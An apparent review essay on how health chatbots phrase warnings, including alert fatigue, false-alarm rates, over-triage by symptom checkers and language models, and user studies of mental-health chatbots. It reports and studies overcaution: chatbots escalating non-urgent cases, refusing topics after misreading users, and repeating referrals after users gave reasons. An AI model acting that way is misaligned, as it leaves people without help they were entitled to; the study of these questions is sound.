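Experiments on wording typically compare controlling language, such as "you must" or "you have to", with language that leaves the reader a choice, such as "you could" or "consider". Controlling language generally makes readers feel more pressured and angrier, and readers who feel this way tend to agree with the message less. Most of this work concerns everyday habits, where the reader loses little by refusing. In an emergency, an order such as "go now" also conveys how urgent the problem is more clearly than "you may want to get this checked", and for some users that information may matter more than the tone.

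Chatbots do not seem to give many orders. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), Amelung, Bean and colleagues had two experts rate 12 health conversations with three older language models. The models typically recommended steps and rarely commanded them, and they left users room to raise their own concerns. But the experts thought a chatbot that kept pointing to other sources of help without giving any itself could come across as rejecting or even hostile. If so, a chatbot can annoy people without giving orders. The sample is tiny, and the experts judged how users might feel without asking them.

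### A chatbot that patients found pushy

Researchers have asked some patients about pressure from Asa, an AI receptionist that a general practice in North London uses to invite patients to cervical screening through WhatsApp. The University of Surrey press release *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026), about a study in the journal *Lingua*, describes interviews with patients at the practice and a survey of 300 people eligible for screening.

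Patients who liked Asa described it as friendly, kind and "not forceful". Several said its female name and manner made it easier to disclose sensitive information, such as having to cancel because of a period, than with a male receptionist. But many found reminders within 24 hours intrusive and described phrases such as "Let's book you in" as aggressive. Patients with mental health problems or demanding caring duties felt the pressure to answer quickly was unfair.

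The full invitation helps explain why "let's book you in" was called aggressive, even though it is friendlier than "you must attend". *Improving chatbot design and intent recognition* (Dippold, Mold and Ghosh, 2025) reproduces two versions. Both tell the patient that she is due for screening, continue with "let's get you booked in", and ask whether she has a date in mind or would like the next available appointment. Either answer leads to a booking. Neither version gives her the option to say that she isn't sure, would like to wait or doesn't want to be screened. The February 2025 version does offer to answer questions, which gives a hesitant patient another way to reply. I think people can feel pushed when a message is worded as if they have already agreed, even if its tone is warm.

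The press release only weakly supports its headline. It does not report how many people disliked the wording, how a pushier invitation compared with a gentler one, or whether anyone who found Asa aggressive skipped the screening. The most consistent complaints were instead about data security, impersonation and the blurred line between human and AI. An early invitation told patients they could chat to Asa as they would with a real person, and many found this suspicious. Dippold, the lead researcher, warns that the health service loses patients entirely if they disengage because a chatbot feels pushy. That worry is reasonable, but the release contains no evidence of how often this happens.

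A screening invitation also differs from emergency advice because it goes to someone who feels well and hasn't asked for it, and waiting a week does little harm. The woman with the tight chest started the conversation herself, and an hour's delay may matter. She might accept more pressure than a healthy patient would, or less if she has already explained why she can't go.

### A mild disclaimer that changed people's plans

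An experiment with voice assistants shows that even a mild warning can affect what people intend to do. Bickmore recruited 32 people for *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021) and gave each of them four questions about medicines to read aloud, including one about which headache remedy to take while on a blood thinner. A researcher simulated the assistants by triggering recorded answers, each containing advice that could have caused harm in the situation described.

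In the experiment, an assistant repeated the question back, either correctly or garbled, and then gave advice. After the advice, it either stopped or added that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Each participant experienced all four combinations and said each time what they would do next.

Participants chose to contact a doctor or another health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (about 30%) and 4 of the 64 without it (about 6%). The disclaimer had no significant effect on which assistant they chose to talk to again about medicines.

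This result is encouraging for mild warnings but isn't evidence about strong ones. The disclaimer described no danger and gave no order, and nobody heard a more forceful version. Even with the disclaimer, participants in about 70% of trials didn't plan to contact a professional. Across all the trials, 42% planned to follow the assistant's wrong suggestion. Participants were only stating plans for invented problems, so nobody had to find or pay a doctor.

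In interviews afterwards, one participant thought the disclaimer stated the obvious, and another took it as the company covering itself. Some expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. By contrast, when the assistant correctly repeated their question, participants took this as a sign that it had listened, which made them more willing to follow its advice. In this experiment that was dangerous, because the advice was bad. When the advice is good, as in the chest-tightness case, the user might be more willing to follow it if the assistant shows that it has understood her situation.

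### Three ways to warn about a tight chest

The two theories and the trial averages predict different responses from the woman to a stronger warning. Suppose the chatbot answers her message about the cost in one of three ways. All three replies describe the same danger but differ in what comes after that description.

1. "This could be a heart attack, and it could kill you. You must go to an emergency department now."
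2. "This could be a heart attack, and it could kill you. An emergency department can test for one, and early treatment can save your life. In the US, the hospital has to examine you even if you can't pay."
3. "This could be a heart attack, and it could kill you. I strongly recommend going to an emergency department now, but the decision is yours."

| Reply | Extended parallel process model | Reactance theory | Averages from fear-appeal trials |
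|---|---|---|---|
| Order | She feels more afraid and no more able to go, so she denies the danger or leaves | She resents the order and resists it | She is slightly more likely to go than after a milder warning |
| Practical information | She goes, if she believes that treatment works and that the hospital will see her | She has little to resist, because the reply contains no order | She is more likely to go than after the order, because the reply explains that treatment works |
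| Choice | She still feels unable to go, so she reacts much as she would to the order | She resists least, because the reply confirms her freedom to refuse | She reacts much as she would to the order, because the danger is the same |

The theories disagree most about the choice version. Reminding the woman that the decision is hers should help if she closed the chat because the chatbot was ordering her about. If she closed it because she was frightened and saw no way to pay, the reminder won't help, and it could do harm by suggesting that a possible heart attack can reasonably wait until morning.

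The reply with practical information does best or nearly best in every column, so without further evidence I would choose it. Its last sentence is very different from telling her that she can do it. US hospitals that take part in Medicare, which includes nearly all of those with emergency departments, must examine anyone who comes in with a possible emergency, whether or not they can pay. They can still bill her afterwards, and a chatbot that hid this would mislead her. If she is worried about the bill, even this reply may fail, and the chatbot would need to find out more about what is stopping her.

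All three replies mention the heart attack. The trials give designers little reason to remove that mention for fear of scaring users away. On average, people who learn of a serious danger are somewhat more likely to protect themselves, and a user who doesn't know that her symptoms could be fatal has less reason to go to hospital.

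## Does repeating a warning wear it out?

Most experiments on wording tested a single message, but a chatbot can repeat a warning in every reply and again in the next chat. Hospital researchers use the term "alert fatigue" when people who receive many warnings respond to them less, especially if most of the warnings prove needless. The term covers three processes with different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

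Habituation is a fading response to a repeated signal that has no consequence, and it doesn't require any judgement about the signal. People stop noticing a sentence that appears at the end of every reply, and new wording or a new position on the screen can make them notice it again.

People discount warnings when they judge them to be inaccurate. If a chatbot has sent someone to hospital for a rash, a headache and a sore throat, and all three turned out to be harmless, he may reasonably take its fourth warning less seriously. Rewording the warning won't help, because he has read it and doesn't believe it.

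Even a new and correct warning can annoy people if it interrupts what they are doing. One staff member interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing an alert about resuscitation plans because it appeared just as they opened a patient's chart "with a very specific goal". Some of the patients who called Asa's reminders intrusive may have felt much the same.

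### Why most alarms are false

Emergencies are rare among people who consult a symptom checker, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people use one and 20 of them (2%) have an emergency. The tool sends 19 of those 20 (95%) to hospital, along with 196 of the other 980 (20%). Of its 215 alarms, 19 are real, or about 9%.

The share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of users who have an emergency, *s* is the share of emergencies the tool catches, and *f* is the share of other users it alarms needlessly. With *p* at 2% and *s* at 95%, lowering *f* has the following effect.

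| Non-emergencies that trigger an alarm | Needless alarms per 1,000 users | Real alarms per 1,000 users | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 19 | 9% |
| 10% | 98 | 19 | 16% |
| 5% | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 49% |

Halving the false alarms nearly doubles the share of alarms that are real, but most are still false. That share also depends heavily on how common emergencies are among the tool's users. If 10% of users had an emergency, 35% of the original tool's alarms would be real.

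Regular users are likely to get a false alarm before a real one. If a chatbot raises false alarms about 20% of harmless problems, someone who asks about five unrelated harmless problems has a 67% chance of getting at least one. At a 10% rate, the chance is 41%.

Ignoring the alarms is dangerous, even for a user who has correctly noticed that most of them are false. A 9% chance of an emergency is about one in 11, and most people would go to hospital if they believed they had that chance of a heart attack.

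A less cautious tool could make up for missing one more emergency if slightly more people followed its advice, but only if people do respond to its better accuracy. Suppose that halving the needless alarms means catching 18 of the 20 emergencies instead of 19. If half of the people whose emergencies are caught follow the advice, the cautious tool gets 9.5 of them to hospital on average. The less cautious tool gets more people there if over 53% follow its advice.

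### How often current tools over-triage

The 20% in this example is realistic for at least one symptom checker. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* (Morse, Ostberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 26,646 assessments at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group that used a chatbot made by Ada Health. The chatbot gave high-urgency advice in 29.0% of assessments: call an ambulance (6.7%), seek emergency care (13.9%) or get medical advice within four hours (8.3%). It told only 1% of users that they could safely manage at home.

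These figures are alarm rates, and nobody checked how many of the alarms were needless. Excluding the four-hour advice, the chatbot told 20.6% of users to seek emergency care. If 2% of users had an emergency, at most about a tenth of those alarms were right. If 10% did, which is possible among people who seek out a hospital's symptom checker, up to about half were right. Morse and colleagues note that American nurse helplines gave high-urgency advice in 19.7% to 48.6% of calls, so the chatbot did not give urgent advice unusually often.

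To measure over-triage, researchers need a correct answer for each case, and they usually write the cases themselves. The older results are now mainly of historical interest. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, entered 50 written cases into 12 symptom checkers in early 2020. When a patient could have managed at home, the checkers recommended a health service about half the time. Symptom checkers had already become less cautious by then. According to Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, they made 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error in 2015, but 1.1 in 2020.

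Tests on real patients are still scarce. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies up to November 2025 and found only four that qualified, none of which evaluated a language model. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29% for the main tools. One of the studies also tested Ada's symptom checker, which over-triaged 57.1% of patients. In another, 53% of patients whom a COVID-19 tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The visit records don't show whether those patients received false alarms or ignored real ones.

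Researchers have so far tested language models mostly on written cases, and the results depend on what counts as an alarm. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's health product gave overly urgent advice in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent cases. Most of these responses recommended a scheduled doctor's visit, and none recommended an emergency department. Such advice could make users think the product is overcautious, but it is much less alarming than a false warning about a heart attack.

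The same test is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure comes from variations on just four written cases, and that ChatGPT Health had to answer by choosing one of four letters. When they gave the four cases to six other models, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format of the question and answer. The same caution applies to over-triage rates measured in a single format.

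*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) measures needless urgency separately from milder overcaution. The study gave 11 models 269 patient messages and counted how often they recommended same-day or emergency care when the case did not require it. Without special instructions, the rate ranged from 1.8% to 26.6%. HuatuoGPT-o1 had the lowest rate but missed 86.3% of urgent cases, while GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest and missed 5.9%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 18.3% and missed 15.7% of urgent cases. If 2% of its users needed urgent care, about 9% of its urgent advice would be right, the same as in the worked example.

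Reducing needless alarms does not always mean missing more urgent cases. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer of both errors. *ALLMTS* (2026) reports a larger improvement from making a language model work through the guidelines that telephone nurses use. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* also reports better results on breathing problems than the older scores would suggest.

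| Test | Tools and cases | Needless escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Ceney and colleagues | 12 symptom checkers in 2020, written cases | 52% of self-care cases sent to a health service |
| Alamoudi and colleagues | Rule-based tools, real patients | 8% to 29% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, written cases | 65% of non-urgent cases, none to an emergency department |
| Hua and colleagues | 11 language models, reconstructed patient messages | 2% to 27% of non-urgent messages treated as urgent |
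| *ALLMTS* | Language models, 50 nurse-line scenarios | Up to 50% without the guidelines, at most 2% with them |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, respiratory questions | 5% to 7% |

The rates have different denominators, so the table can't rank the tools. It does show that heavy over-triage is no longer unavoidable.

Users also see more warnings than these rates suggest. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading. Hua and colleagues quote a ChatGPT reply to a user who had written only that they felt dizzy. It listed more than a dozen signs that would justify calling 911 and asked about the user's symptoms only at the end. Their scoring does not count "call an ambulance if..."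 as urgent advice. A user who sees such warnings in most replies could easily stop reading them, even though they are not false alarms.

### Crying wolf

Tornado warnings are a large-scale test of discounting, because roughly three-quarters of US warnings have been false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. In a survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), people in counties with more false alarms were also less likely to have taken protective action.

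Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. The false-alarm rate in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. Respondents' estimates of the rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, as Trainor and colleagues had also found. If people don't know how often local warnings are wrong, conscious discounting cannot easily explain the extra deaths. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that matter, such as how people learn of a warning or where they can shelter.

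A tornado warning goes to a whole area, and people can check it by looking outside or turning on the television. Sheltering usually takes a few minutes. A needless trip to an emergency department can take a night and cost hundreds of dollars, so one false alarm from a chatbot may damage trust more than several from a weather service. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have followed chatbot users after a needless trip.

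Hospital staff have stronger reasons to discount alarms because they hear so many. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and in some hospitals staff switched the alerts off. Chatbot users get far fewer warnings than nurses get alarms, but they have less training to tell which ones matter.

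### Notifications from health apps

Trials of phone notifications can show whether a repeated prompt loses its effect, because an app can repeatedly randomise whether to send one. In these micro-randomised trials, researchers compare the moments when people received a prompt with the moments when they didn't.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, used this method in a six-week trial. The trial enrolled 44 people, and 37 completed it, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). At five points each day, the app chose at random whether to suggest some activity. Over the whole trial, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by an average of 14%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start but shrank over the following weeks. Similarly, daily motivational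 texts to 93 students added about 730 steps a day at first and fewer later.

The designers of HeartSteps expected some of this. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that they aimed for about two suggestions a day to limit the burden on users and the risk of habituation. Users could also switch suggestions off for up to eight hours. Habituation or growing annoyance could explain a fading effect, and step counts alone can't show which. False alarms are an unlikely cause, because a suggestion to take a walk isn't a prediction that could prove wrong.

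In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) studied 349 new users of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Every evening for 30 days, they randomly assigned each user to receive a notification or nothing. Users opened the app within an hour on about 13% of the evenings with a notification and 4% of those without one. After adjustment, a notification made opening the app 3.5 times as likely.

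Over a full day, the figures were about 35% and 28%. The gap had narrowed from 9 percentage points after an hour to 7, so some notifications prompted visits that would have happened later that day anyway.

The best estimate is that the effect barely faded, from 3.8 times as likely on the first day to about 3.1 times by the end of the month. However, the data are also consistent with a fall by half or a modest rise. A set of 30 new messages worked about as well as one standard sentence, so variety made little difference here.

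Bell and colleagues also compared how long people kept using the app under different notification policies, which is the closest these trials come to measuring whether reminders drive people away. They counted someone as having left after seven days without use. The median time before leaving was 11 days with a fixed daily notification, 11 days with the random schedule and 7 days with no notifications. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the trial recruited fewer than a third of the 2,000 people it needed, but the researchers found no sign that a daily reminder makes people leave sooner.

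*The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications* describes a smaller trial of a stress management app. People in the daily group received an average of ten notifications and acted on two, while those in the occasional group received between four and five and acted on just under one. Both groups acted on roughly a fifth, so people who received more than twice as many notifications were not noticeably less likely to act on each one. The groups were small, and individuals varied greatly.

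Bell and colleagues suggest that notifications may work better if an app adapts them to how recently a person has used it. A chatbot has an advantage because it can read what the user has just written, while a scheduled notification goes out at eight in the evening whatever the user is doing. But these trials provide little direct guidance about warnings. The users had chosen an app to help them change a habit, and the notifications encouraged them to continue. Opening the app was easy, and ignoring a notification carried no immediate danger. None of the users had just explained why they couldn't do what the message suggested.

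### Tired of health messages

Researchers on health campaigns study a related problem called message fatigue, the feeling of having heard too much about a topic and finding the messages repetitive, tiring and dull (So, Kim and Cohen, 2017). In a survey about weight by Kim and So (2018), people with more message fatigue reported paying less attention to messages about it and resisting them more. Both reactions were associated with weaker intentions to follow the advice. But people who dislike advice about their weight may also be quicker to call it repetitive, so a survey can't show that the repetition came first.

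Even health professionals remember less when they receive more messages. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a trial by Baseman and colleagues in which each additional public health message per week was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling a message's content. The trial randomised the delivery method but not the number of messages. It also measured recall, which matters less in a chat because the warning stays on the screen.

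A campaign's audience has usually heard the facts many times and from different sources. The woman with the tight chest is reading about her own symptoms, perhaps for the first time. She may be tired of hearing that smoking causes heart disease and still be surprised to learn that she might be having a heart attack.

### When the reminder comes back after a refusal

The software in a doctor's office is the closest of these examples to a chatbot that repeats itself. Ancker and colleagues examined 1.27 million clinical reminders and 326,000 drug warnings that 112 clinicians received at community health centres in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. A reminder might recommend a flu vaccine or a diabetes test when the clinician opened a patient's record. The clinician could accept or override it, and the software could show it again at a later visit. This is one of the few large datasets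 in which the same person refuses a piece of advice and then receives it again.

Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

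Ancker and colleagues attribute this to overload from alerts that contain little new information. Their evidence for habituation was weak. They followed six new reminders for at least six months, and the response peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But an earlier study they cite found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

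The effect of the number of alerts is also less clear than the headline figures suggest. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept the other reminders, which simple overload would not explain. However, the study compared different clinicians without randomising how many alerts they received, and those with the most reminders may have had more complicated patients or less suitable reminders. A children's hospital provides better evidence that the quality of alerts matters. After it removed irrelevant drug warnings, pharmacists' override rate fell modestly, from 93% to 86%.

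When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they also overrode 87.9% of the repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. The gap mainly shows that a first refusal predicts later ones, rather than that repetition made the reminders less effective. A clinician who declines a vaccine reminder because the patient is allergic, for example, will decline it next time for the same reason, even if the repeats don't annoy them.

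Repetition still had some effect. Clinicians accepted about one in eight of the reminders that came back after a refusal, compared with one in a thousand drug warnings. A plausible explanation is that circumstances change more often for reminders. A patient who came in with a fever in October may be well enough for a vaccine in November, while a drug combination that the doctor judged acceptable in October will usually still be acceptable when the prescription needs renewing.

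Unlike these clinicians, a chatbot's user has no medical training, so her refusal is weaker evidence of whether the warning is correct. She is also deciding about her own body and money. The clinic software repeated its reminder at a later visit, while a chatbot usually repeats its warning within seconds, before anything can have changed.

Fatigue is therefore a poor explanation for what happened in the chest-tightness case. The warning was repeated only once, so the woman had no time to become habituated, and she had no evidence that the first warning was false. She might have been tired of warnings from earlier chats about harmless complaints. But if she had never used the chatbot before, she most likely rejected the second warning, like the first, because she could not afford to go.

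## What do users say about being sent elsewhere by a chatbot?

Researchers have begun to ask people why they turned down a chatbot's referral. Most of this research concerns mental health support, where someone who is lonely or grieving may have wanted the conversation itself. A referral then directs them away from the help they came for. The woman with the tight chest, by contrast, came for information, so she had less to lose from a referral.

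The most detailed study is *Beyond the Single Turn*, which in August 2025 surveyed 32 people in the US who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. It then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries, most of whom used Pi, a chatbot made by Inflection.

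### Refusing, referring and repeating

Users often complain about a chatbot's "guardrails" without distinguishing between three behaviours.

| What the chatbot does | An example from the interviews | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to talk about something | A man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he aged. The chatbot answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor | Not on that subject |
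| Adds a referral and keeps talking | Pi encouraged a 44-year-old American to talk to her or his therapist "if things got too dark" | Yes |
| Repeats a referral | A chatbot kept telling Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic, to speak to a professional after she had explained that a crisis line hadn't helped | Yes, but the answer hardly changes |

Of these behaviours, only repeating a referral counts as persistence. A chatbot can repeat a referral without refusing to talk, and Nepal and colleagues measured this repetition. But one reply can combine several of these behaviours, as the answer about alcohol did. *Beyond the Single Turn* also defines a refusal as any reply that doesn't engage with a request in the way the user expected, including one that changes the subject. Its findings therefore can't show which behaviour upset people most.

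Anna's account most resembles the chest-tightness case. She told the chatbot that she was depressed and didn't know what to do next, and it advised her to see a professional. She replied that she had already called the local crisis line without success. The chatbot kept saying that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person, while she argued that it was better because it listened. Like the woman with the tight chest, she had given a reason and got the same advice back. But the chatbot also told her that it couldn't help, so her frustration may have come as much from the refusal as from the repetition.

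The other clear description of persistence comes from Ajmani and colleagues' survey of people in crisis. One respondent wrote that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This person grew frustrated, didn't call and went to sleep. We don't know whether a different reply would have led to a call. Most of the other complaints in these studies are about a chatbot that refused, misunderstood the user or gave a stock answer.

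### From expectation to aftermath

*Beyond the Single Turn* divides the experience of a refusal into five phases: what the user expects beforehand, what triggers the refusal, how the chatbot words it, where it sends the user, and what happens afterwards. This helps because a problem in one phase can look like a problem in another. For example, a user who seems angry about a referral may be angry that the chatbot misread the question.

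Expectations can make a refusal hurt more. One man began to think of ChatGPT as a friend after newspaper articles and people he knew told him about others who talk to chatbot characters. He was angry when it wouldn't discuss something, because he felt a friend should talk about anything. Another man saw his chatbot as a tool, but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it declined to help him during an online argument. The professionals wanted companies to explain a chatbot's limits before people come to rely on it. One compared this to telling new patients that a therapist must act if they seem likely to kill themselves.

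The trigger was often a misunderstanding. The man who mentioned alcohol was talking about getting older and hadn't asked for medical advice. After the refusal, he felt that the chatbot was no longer on his side and began to worry about how it might use what he had told it. The chatbot told a woman who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer that it couldn't break curses for her, which she had never asked it to do. Politer wording wouldn't have solved either problem. Both users suggested that the chatbot should first ask what a person means. The Dutch app's users who couldn't tell their full story had a similar complaint.

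Opinions on wording were less predictable. Users distinguished "hard" refusals, which state flatly that the chatbot can't help, from "soft" ones, which steer a friendly conversation towards another topic. Hard refusals made one woman feel ashamed, as if she had brought up something improper, but she came to prefer them because she could at least tell that she had set off a safety rule. She had learned to recognise the stock phrases in soft refusals, and they spoiled a voice she relied on for support. Softer wording can therefore make matters worse for an experienced user like her. She did like an apology from the companion app Replika, which said it was still learning how to talk about the topic, because this presented the limitation as the app's rather than hers.

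People reacted differently to being refused. One man decided that the chatbot had stopped him for a reason and felt better. Another accepted that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help him. The woman who had asked about prayer switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. Whether such a switch does harm depends on the second chatbot's advice, which the study did not examine.

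A more worrying reaction came from A.D., a 25-year-old American interviewed by Siddals and colleagues. After a chatbot flagged one of his messages, he started avoiding similar subjects because he felt that the guardrails almost did more harm than good when they went wrong. His first-hand account describes withholding information, which chat logs can't reveal. However, he was reacting to a flagged message, not to repeated advice.

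Patients hold things back from human therapists too. One of the professionals described clients who, after a call to the police about their suicidal intentions, said they would keep quiet next time. A therapist can try to rebuild trust over later sessions, but the professionals doubted that a chatbot could.

### Why a referral can feel dismissive

Users who objected to being referred to someone better qualified usually had a specific reason why that person was no use to them or posed a risk.

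One woman worried that if she called 988, the US suicide and crisis line, police might come to her door to check on her. When she had contacted the line before, it had checked information about her location, which she felt invaded her privacy. *Beyond the Single Turn* confirms that US crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send emergency services, sometimes including police, when they judge that a life is in immediate danger. A chatbot that recommends 988 again gives her no reason to think this won't happen to her.

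The man who had mentioned alcohol said that being advised to see a doctor made him feel "infantilized", because he had a computer and a telephone and knew that doctors existed. He compared it to the advice on a packet of headache pills to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than three days. He guessed that almost nobody follows it. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since most callers in Yorkshire went to hospital when NHS 111 told them to, though those callers, unlike him, had asked where to go.

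Some advice didn't account for what the person could do. The woman who feared a police visit also manages a disability, and she described suggestions such as taking a walk outside as ableist and sometimes upsetting. These are self-care tips rather than referrals, but they fail in a similar way because they don't fit the user's circumstances.

The interviews contain less direct evidence about cost. One man thought people would turn to humans instead of AI if mental health care were affordable, and a participant in China told Siddals and colleagues that local therapy was scarce or too expensive. Nobody quoted in either study describes turning down a particular referral because of its price, but six or 19 interviews can easily miss a common reason.

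A larger survey shows how many people face such obstacles before the chatbot has recommended anything. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Just over half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 31% couldn't afford professional support, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

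These are reasons for choosing AI rather than for rejecting its advice, but they all still apply after a referral. Also, 71% of the participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. They were already getting the professional help that a chatbot would advise them to seek, although the advice might still prompt them to bring an appointment forward.

### The case for referring people anyway

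The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later said it had been right to tell him to seek help, and he wished he had listened earlier without getting angry. He also called himself lucky because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre and could get there if the bus was running. His change of mind is a reason not to judge a referral by the user's first reaction. His story also suggests that people more easily come to accept advice they can act on.

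The professionals largely defended referral. They mainly argued that nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret what a chatbot improvises, so it is safest to refer the person to someone trained. They acknowledged the drawback, and one said that a bare crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another replied, in effect, that people can misread any answer, so the risk of a bad reaction isn't a particular reason to avoid referral. This is a good case for making a referral but a weaker one for ending the conversation, and it gives little support to repeating the referral after the person has explained what is wrong with it.

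Survey ratings from the same study weakly support this. Participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to neutral. With so few people and such widely spread answers, the gap could easily be due to chance. The descriptions also drew on news stories and social media posts, which mostly report bad experiences. Across both groups, participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49). The man's change of heart fits that pattern, but most raters were only imagining the long term.

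Varadarajan and colleagues found much more approval. In their study, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and most of those people thought that chatbots should do it. The exact level of approval is unclear, because the paper lists referral among behaviours that 72% to 87% endorsed outright but elsewhere gives 97.9% for referral alone. The higher figure may include people who answered that it depends on the situation. By contrast, 64% of those who had received generic or repetitive replies said that a chatbot should not respond that way. These findings are compatible, because a person can want a chatbot to mention a crisis line and dislike getting a stock paragraph about it.

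The survey also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The researchers combined the rankings into a score from −3 (preferring continued conversation) to +3 (preferring resources or a handover). The average was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with some, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk.

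Varadarajan and colleagues see a tension because people want escalation least where clinical guidelines would most strongly recommend it. But a score of 0.07 means that the people at highest risk were about evenly balanced between the two approaches, not against referral.

People may approve of the advice without acting on it. In the survey, participants whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support more often were not detectably more likely to report contacting a professional after a conversation. However, the estimate is imprecise and consistent with odds from a third lower to 86% higher. When a chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer, participants had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Chatbots may make that suggestion mainly to people who have mentioned a supportive friend, so it may not have caused the contact.

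Some people interviewed by Siddals and colleagues also did not resist being referred. The American whom Pi encouraged to talk to a therapist found that the chatbot and the therapist agreed. A 60-year-old man said that using a chatbot had helped him start therapy. The chatbot kept talking to each of them, which may be why neither described feeling rejected.

### What people in crisis did next

For most respondents to the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, the crisis meant overwhelming distress. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts.

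None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently recommended one. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that such referrals don't lead people to helplines and sometimes increase distress. The paper doesn't report how many respondents had received a helpline referral, so the failure rate is unknown. More than half had never tried a helpline, so many were probably unlikely to call one whatever the chatbot wrote.

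The same people often did something else useful. About 60% took an evidence-based step: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers regard as less desirable but still a sign that the danger had eased. 79% were satisfied with the conversation. A study that counted only helpline calls would have missed all of these outcomes.

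The survey can't show that the chatbots caused these steps. Respondents chose their most memorable experience, and the survey recruited through Mental Health America, a charity whose readers may be more likely than most people to seek help.

### How often does this happen?

Estimates of how often chatbots' safety measures upset people vary widely depending on whom researchers ask and how. A majority of the 19 people Siddals and colleagues interviewed said that guardrails had disrupted their sense of having a safe place to talk. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 people in Belgium for *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. Only 11% of the general group and 4% of the students reported any negative experience when using a chatbot for mental health support. Their main complaints were feeling misunderstood and being flattered, and the paper doesn't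 list referrals or refusals among the common ones.

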